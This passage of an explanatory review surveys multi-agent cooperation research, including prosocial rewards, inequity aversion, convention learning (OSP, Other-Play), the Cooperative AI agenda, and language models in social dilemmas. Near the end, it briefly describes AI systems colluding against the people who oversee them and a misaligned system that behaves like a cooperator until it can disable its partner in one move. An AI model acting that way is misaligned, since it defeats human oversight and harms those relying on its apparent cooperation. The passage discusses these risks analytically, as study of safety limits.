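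Peysakhovich and Lerer also built games in which cooperating takes a series of moves. In Harvest, two agents on a small grid can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both of them 2. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent helped little. The stag chases the nearer agent, so early in training that agent tends to run into it alone and learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had a reason to keep the other from being gored. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt, because they almost never stepped on it at the same moment and so had little chance to learn from the prosocial reward for catching it.

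The two researchers named three costs:

- **Exploitation.** If the game is really a social dilemma, the partner can take advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used to explain amTFT, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ values being cheated at 2.5, the average of its own 0 and its partner's 5. Mutual defection is worth only 1 to it, so it goes on cooperating with a constant defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommended conditional strategies for such games.
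- **Noise.** When an agent has little influence on its partner's reward, adding that reward to its own mostly adds noise, which slows learning.
- **Partners that don't adapt.** Against someone who hunts half the time and never changes, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps hunting and averages −1, when it could have had 1 by foraging.

### Guilt and envy instead of a sum

The noise gets worse in larger groups, where most of the total reward is unrelated to any one agent's actions. Partly for this reason, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion rather than training agents on the group's total reward. It called the dislike of being ahead "guilt" and the dislike of being behind "envy". Since players collect rewards at different moments, each agent compared running averages that gave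 more weight to recent rewards.

Whether guilt or envy helped more depended on the game. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, groups of five guilty agents did well, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In the other game, an orchard also called Harvest but unrelated to the one above, apples stop growing back if agents pick an area bare. Guilt helped only a little there, while one envious agent among five was enough to protect the orchard by fining those who took too much. But each fine took 50 points from its target and an apple was worth 1, so the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

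Guilty agents, like prosocial ones, are easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Envy leads agents to punish others, which a prosocial reward does not, but it has serious drawbacks. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward that represents these feelings, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it works largely by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

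### Learning a convention from a few observations

None of these rewards can teach an agent which side of the road to drive on, because both sides are equally good for everyone. Languages pose the same problem. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained pairs of networks to play a communication game. One network saw two images and sent a symbol for one of them to the second network, which had to pick the right image. Trained pairs succeeded in at least 99% of games. The symbols had no meaning before training, and the meanings they acquired only partly matched human categories.

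For an agent that has to join an existing group, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed adding a little imitation to self-play. The agent trains in a simulator, but it also has a small set $D$ of observations from the real group, each recording a situation and what somebody did in it. In principle, a designer could compute every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that fits $D$ best. In a complex game this is hopeless, so observationally augmented self-play (OSP) has each simulated player maximize

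$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(s,a).$$

The first term is player $i$'s expected reward, given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. The second is the log-likelihood of player $i$'s observed actions under its policy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (The paper prints this as a loss to be minimized but reverses only the reward's sign, which would train agents to avoid the observed actions.) Self-play teaches the agent how to play well, so the observations only have to steer it to the right equilibrium.

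Lerer and Peysakhovich supported this with a theorem about a simpler procedure, in which two players start from policies corrected to match the observations and then take turns switching to their exact best reply. The theorem assumes that whenever one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply moves closer to it too. Under this assumption, the correction never takes learning out of the convention's basin of attraction, and some observations make the basin larger.

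Forcing players to match the observations throughout training is riskier, because it can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all A and all B. But if one player is forced to choose A, then one A and four Bs is also stable. A designer can rule this out by shrinking $\lambda$ to zero during training, though a constant $\lambda$ of 1 worked in the experiments.

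The researchers tested OSP in three games, always with trained agents as the existing group:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents moved around a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for OSP to learn the right one. Imitation alone could not learn to drive from so little data.
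- **Language.** A speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. With one symbol per landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, who only needs to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to move. OSP worked for both with relatively few observations.
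- **Stag Hunt.** Here hunting alone carried no penalty, but self-play still failed to find joint hunting in any run. With a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, OSP often learned to hunt, and it earned more than agents that had trained together by self-play.

To get partners that hunted, the researchers had to change the payoffs in training so that plants were worth nothing and an agent hunting alone earned a little. So OSP can reach an equilibrium with a very small basin of attraction, but only if other agents already play it. If OSP observed a group that forages, it would learn to forage, whereas a prosocial reward favors hunting regardless of what others have done before.

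OSP also assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium. A few observations can therefore be very informative, since they only have to distinguish between a handful of stable patterns. If the group is still changing its customs, or its members make systematic mistakes, self-play may lead the agent to a stable pattern that nobody follows.

### Imitation after OSP

An observation in OSP includes the situation a person was responding to, which can be hard to record. A visitor to England, for example, can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver was reacting to. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, built on OSP to also learn from actions recorded without their situations. They added a second network trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's, and rewarded the agent when that network misclassified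 its actions as the group's. In each of three tasks, for at least one number of complete observations, their method did as well as the alternatives did with twice as many. It still needed a few complete observations, because knowing which signals a group uses does not reveal what each one means.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with people in no-press Diplomacy, a version of the board game in which seven players compete for territory and have to cooperate through their moves alone, without talking. Their paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, cited OSP for the point that people may use only a few of the many possible conventions. Lerer was one of the lead authors; Peysakhovich was not involved. The team trained an imitation policy $\tau$ on a large collection of human games rather than a few observations.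 Their agent, Diplodocus, maximized its reward minus a penalty, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, that grows as its policy $\pi$ departs from $\tau$.

Sixty-two people took part in 200 games, each with six humans and one AI agent. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with an equal share of 14%. An agent trained by self-play from scratch averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, but it played at least at expert level.

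OSP's theorem concerns only the starting point of learning, and in a game as complex as Diplomacy, a good starting point was not enough. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that began self-play from the human imitation policy but was not penalized afterwards for departing from it. It drifted away from human play and scored 15% against a mixed population of AI agents, compared with 28–29% for Diplodocus, which kept the penalty during self-play.

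Research on driving has taken a similar direction. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) cites OSP and uses human driving data to penalize self-play agents for departing from human behavior. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents with and without such a penalty learned to drive about equally well, but those without it moved steadily further from human behavior during training.

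### Partners nobody has observed

Sometimes there is no behavior to imitate, for instance when two companies' cars meet in a new kind of traffic situation. Hu, Lerer and colleagues, including Peysakhovich, studied this case in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) and contrasted it with OSP, which needs data on the partner's behavior. In the simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

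Other-Play finds such choices by randomly relabeling the interchangeable parts of the game for each agent during training, so that arbitrary codes stop working. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you see everyone's cards but your own, the interchangeable parts are the colors. The table shows average scores out of 25. In the "extra task", agents learn to predict whether a card is playable.

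| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-Play with extra task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The extra task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, and the two together did best. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

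Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and its optimality proof assumes that the partner was trained in the same way. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) avoids the list by strongly rewarding randomness during training, which discourages arbitrary codes. This method set a new record for separately trained agents in Hanabi, but in another game, Yokai, it seemed to require so much randomness that agents could not coordinate at all.

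Removing arbitrary codes also does not help when no option stands out. If two agents trained with Other-Play have to pick the same one of five equivalent cards, they can only guess. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) let each agent see where its partner is directing its attention, as people do by following each other's gaze. This gave the best scores between separately trained agents in all three games they tried, but it requires partners that share this information.

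Other recent methods prepare an agent for a variety of partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) blocked off parts of the game in training to produce a wider range of imperfect partners. They reported good results with people as well. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) infers what its partner intends in a cooking game and picks a matching strategy from a prepared set.

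In *ConventionPlay*, which cites OSP, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) questioned whether an agent should always adopt its partner's convention. A new cook, for example, might suggest a better division of labor if the others can switch. They trained an agent with some partners that knew one convention and others that could follow several, but not all. The agent learned to hold out a few steps for a better convention before giving in. They reported gains of 10–50% with adaptable partners and losses of 0–5% with inflexible ones when conventions differed in value, though in one version of a manufacturing task the loss was about seven points out of 100. They also doubted that Other-Play suits human partners, since people often settle on conventions from their own history rather than whatever stands out in the game.

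Language models already know a lot about human conventions when they start these games. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5% for coordination on the hard setting without any training on the game, almost the same as the 17.6% that reinforcement learning agents scored after a billion steps of practice. But each team consisted of copies of a single model, so the agents never worked with a partner from another developer.

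## What reached the cooperative AI agenda, and what carries over to advanced AI

Cooperative AI became a named field in December 2020, when Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) published its research agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind. The group thought AI research had paid too much attention to games in which nobody can gain by cooperating, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. To check, they compared citations to multi-agent research across fields. About 10–15% of those citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They sorted papers by keyword, which is crude, but the gap is large. They wanted more work on games of common interest and of mixed motives, where the players' interests partly agree.

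They organized the field around four capabilities:

- **Understanding** means predicting what others will do, and knowing what they want and believe. Two researchers who would both like to collaborate may still choose different projects if one doesn't know which project the other prefers.
- **Communication** can solve a Stag Hunt. A hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through.
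- **Commitment** is for cases where talk doesn't help. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, you do better by defecting whatever your partner says. But if your partner can bind itself to cooperate if and only if you do, your best choice is to cooperate.
- **Institutions** are conventions, norms and formal rules that help people settle on an equilibrium or change the game's payoffs. Examples include reputation systems and contract law.

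The agenda also separates cooperation from alignment. Aligning an AI system with the person it works for is a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems among parties whose wishes all count. Two perfectly aligned assistants can still end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma if their users' interests conflict.

### What the agenda took from Peysakhovich

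Dafoe and colleagues cite three papers that Peysakhovich co-wrote, but none of his four main papers with Lerer, which cover amTFT, CCC, prosocial rewards and OSP.

They use the 2014 time-pressure study to suggest that most people cooperate by default and consider defecting only on reflection. They do not cite the 21-laboratory replication, which had cast doubt on this three years earlier. The paper on emergent language is one of eight cited for recent work on agents that learn to communicate and collaborate. "Other-Play", which Lerer also co-wrote, is listed among methods for building common ground, as an example of exploiting symmetries. The argument depends little on any of these three citations.

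The agenda shares more ideas with Peysakhovich's work than it cites him for. It explains tit-for-tat by the same four properties that Lerer and Peysakhovich used to define solving a social dilemma, and like their work, it uses which side of the road to drive on as an example of a convention. But it takes the four properties from Axelrod and the driving example from the economist Peyton Young, so the overlap could come from shared reading. Edward Hughes, the agenda's second author, knew of amTFT, since he had co-written the 2019 paper that compared its own imitator agents with amTFT. Peysakhovich had also used the phrase "cooperative AI" in the title of his 2017 talk, but neither fact shows that the agenda's framework came from him.

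Peysakhovich's work also differs from the agenda set out by Dafoe and colleagues. They take agents' basic preferences as given, while a prosocial reward changes those preferences. They also want commitments that others can believe in advance, but an amTFT agent's partner can't see the conditional rule it follows and may have to learn it by being punished.

### Cooperation between agents that are still learning

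The influence is easier to document at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies conflict involving advanced AI. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché, cites the amTFT and CCC papers as work in which agents can plan offline and train punishment policies to deter defection. Clifton and Riché wanted to know what happens when agents can't do this because they enter an unknown environment and have to learn while they interact.

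They described this as a game between the agents' designers. Each designer submits a learning algorithm and receives its long-run average reward as the payoff. In a learning equilibrium, no designer can do better by submitting a different algorithm. This is a stricter test than whether the agents end up in a Nash equilibrium of the game they are learning, because even then a designer might gain by submitting an algorithm that learns differently.

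Their solution works in blocks of time:

1. The designers agree on a welfare function, such as the sum of the agents' rewards.
2. If the partner cooperated throughout the previous block, the agent spends part of the new block improving a policy that maximizes welfare, and the rest using it.
3. If the partner defected, the agent spends the block learning and using a punishment policy instead.
4. Over time, the share of each block that goes to learning shrinks toward zero.

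Clifton and Riché proved that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, among other conditions, each agent can verify whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm.

Real agents usually see only each other's actions, so for the experiments they replaced this check with a statistical test. The agent fits two models to its partner's recent actions, one assuming the partner is a cooperative learner and one allowing any behavior. If the second model fits much better, the agent punishes its partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate. When one played against an ordinary selfish learner, both ended up defecting, so the test protected the agent from exploitation but didn't teach its partner to cooperate. The fixed amTFT agent in Coins did teach a selfish learner to cooperate, though it had the advantage of training in the game beforehand.

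An amTFT agent punishes by playing selfishly, while Clifton and Riché trained a punishment policy to minimize the partner's reward. The second punishment is a stronger deterrent, but it requires training an agent to harm its partner.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2020 agenda mostly covers the capabilities that cooperation needs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, instead classifies what can go wrong. It cites Lerer and Peysakhovich's 2019 paper on OSP for research on the robustness of conventions, and "Other-Play" for coordination between agents with little or no shared history. It also cites the 2021 study of disagreements over fairness, which used amTFT agents, so some of the program's influence on the report was indirect.

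**Miscoordination** happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, where drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. OSP addresses this kind of failure, but it assumes a newcomer is joining an established group. If two newcomers from different groups meet and each adopts the other's convention, they will still clash.

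**Conflict** happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. amTFT and CCC address this problem, which already affects language models. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test of 15 models in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

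Prosocial rewards can help with both problems, but only if a designer has a reason to use them. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help when self-interested companies build the agents independently. This objection is strong in a Prisoner's Dilemma but weaker in a Stag Hunt, where a prosocial agent can benefit its own designer. Agents that can talk, however, may not need a prosocial reward in a Stag Hunt.

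Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing interests that clash with other people's. If they are right, conditional cooperation addresses a more lasting problem than OSP does, at least where agents have time to communicate.

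**Collusion**, such as price fixing, is cooperation that other people don't want. For two competing sellers, keeping prices high is cooperation and cutting them is defection. amTFT agents trained on the sum of the sellers' profits would learn to keep prices high and punish price cuts, because that sum leaves out customers' losses. Much simpler software may already have this effect. After German gas stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

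Collusion could also undermine AI safety proposals that rely on one AI system to check another, because the two could cooperate against the people overseeing them. None of Peysakhovich and Lerer's three mechanisms lets an agent recognize when it shouldn't cooperate.

### Can cooperative skills do more harm than good?

Dafoe and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Agents that cooperate well may exclude or exploit outsiders. The skills involved can also serve coercion, because understanding someone helps an agent find their weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Designers can't just leave coercion out, since cooperation often depends on punishment.

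amTFT is a good example, because it can enforce an unfair arrangement as well as a fair one. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on conditional cooperation, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1. Suppose a designer defines "cooperation" as the partner always cooperating while the agent cheats in every third round. The partner then gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2, while the agent averages 3.67. A patient partner would still rather comply than face permanent defection, so the agent could use the threat of punishment to hold it to these terms.

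In reply, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a hypothesis: large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They gave three reasons:

- Cooperation benefits those who cooperate by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller.
- When everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as in nuclear deterrence. Gains in cooperation add up.
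- In both biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

The first reason is weak in the case of collusion, because a cartel's customers usually lose more than its members gain, since some customers stop buying. The second depends on the skills spreading evenly, which may not happen if one company or country gets much better agents before the others. The third is about which groups survived, but a group can survive without treating outsiders well.

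Still, the hypothesis covers only widely shared gains, and Dafoe and colleagues leave open when it holds. They also suggest favoring skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. A contract that needs everyone's consent is safer in this respect than a commitment that one party can make alone. By that standard, amTFT is riskier than OSP, because amTFT's designer alone decides what to enforce.

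### Language models in social dilemmas

The agents in these papers were small networks trained for one game, while today's agents are mostly language models that can read the rules of a game they have never practiced. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense.

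When the models played each game once, without any mechanism to support cooperation, all six defected throughout. They had instructions to pursue their own payoff, and defection is the game-theoretic choice in all four games. The result shows that the models understood the games, but it gives little evidence of how they would behave with other instructions.

The researchers then added four mechanisms in turn. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

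- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation.** Players get a new partner each round and can see the partner's record.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, and they know its rule in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Then delegating is never worse than choosing for yourself, and if your partner delegates, it earns you 2 instead of at most 1.
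- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its victim 2, it keeps only 1 and the victim gets 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support the same improvements over mutual defection in equilibrium. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best, and repetition produced much less cooperation when co-players varied. Cooperation under the mechanisms increased in a simulated population where more successful models became more common.

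This is encouraging for the study of cooperation, but less so for amTFT and CCC, which depend on repetition. The models chose their own strategies, so the experiment doesn't show that amTFT would have failed with the same partners. It does suggest that designers who can offer contracts or a trusted mediator should try those first. Contracts and mediators require someone to enforce the agreement, and amTFT is more useful where nobody can do that.

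Repetition also requires memory, but more memory doesn't always help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history language models could see. The table gives average cooperation rates, in percent, for two small models playing one social dilemma without step-by-step reasoning.

| History length | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
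| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0 | 99.1 | 85.4 | 58.9 | 71.4 | 30.5 | 25.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B almost always cooperated with a history of length 1, but only a quarter of the time with the longest history. The averages cover three runs, which differed widely at some lengths, and larger models may behave differently. An amTFT agent clears its debit after each punishment so that old offenses can't accumulate, but a language model that rereads every past defection has no such rule unless someone adds one.

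Gemma's perfect cooperation rate isn't necessarily good news either, because it doesn't show whether the model would stop cooperating with a defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Safety and IncentC measures would help here, and would be easy to apply to language models.

### Which assumptions still hold

**Known payoffs.** In Coins, an amTFT agent can work out its partner's gains from the rules of the game. An agent negotiating for a company has to infer what the other side wants, and the other side may have a reason to mislead it. If a partner can convince an amTFT agent that a deviation earned it nothing, the debit stays at zero and the agent does not punish the partner. A CCC agent avoids this problem by using only its own rewards, but it still needs to know what it would earn if both sides cooperated.

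The theorems for amTFT and CCC cover two players who play each other repeatedly. An agent that trades with thousands of others may never meet the same one twice, and then it can't punish a cheat directly. Reputation could replace direct punishment, but only if agents can identify each other and get reliable records of past behavior. A reputation system is the kind of institution the 2020 agenda called for, and no agent can build one alone.

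All three mechanisms require practice in the game itself or a good simulator, and neither is available for most business negotiations. Language models have an advantage here, since those in *CoopEval* used a description of the rules to work out when cooperation would benefit them. A designer could still borrow the structure of amTFT by having a language model estimate the partner's gain and choose a limited punishment. But amTFT's guarantee would not carry over, because it assumes exact values and policies.

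**A designer who chooses the objective.** Peysakhovich and Lerer could set an agent's reward to whatever they liked. With a language model, the developer shapes its general behavior, and the user then gives it a goal. A developer might train a model to be considerate, and a user might then tell it to get the best deal by any means. Tewolde and colleagues similarly point out that prompts and fine-tuning that encourage cooperation work only if users or developers choose to apply them. This is a reason to prefer mechanisms under which even selfish agents do better by cooperating. With amTFT, a selfish partner does better by cooperating, but someone still has to choose to deploy amTFT.

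The last assumption has a deeper problem, because an advanced system might not pursue the objective its designer intended. The four main papers are about agents with conflicting rewards, not misaligned or deceptive ones. Punishment is a poor safeguard against a misaligned system that can gain a lot at once. amTFT's theorem does not cover a system that could disable its partner in one move, because no rounds would remain in which to punish it. Before that move, the system could behave exactly as a cooperator would, and neither amTFT nor CCC would detect anything wrong.
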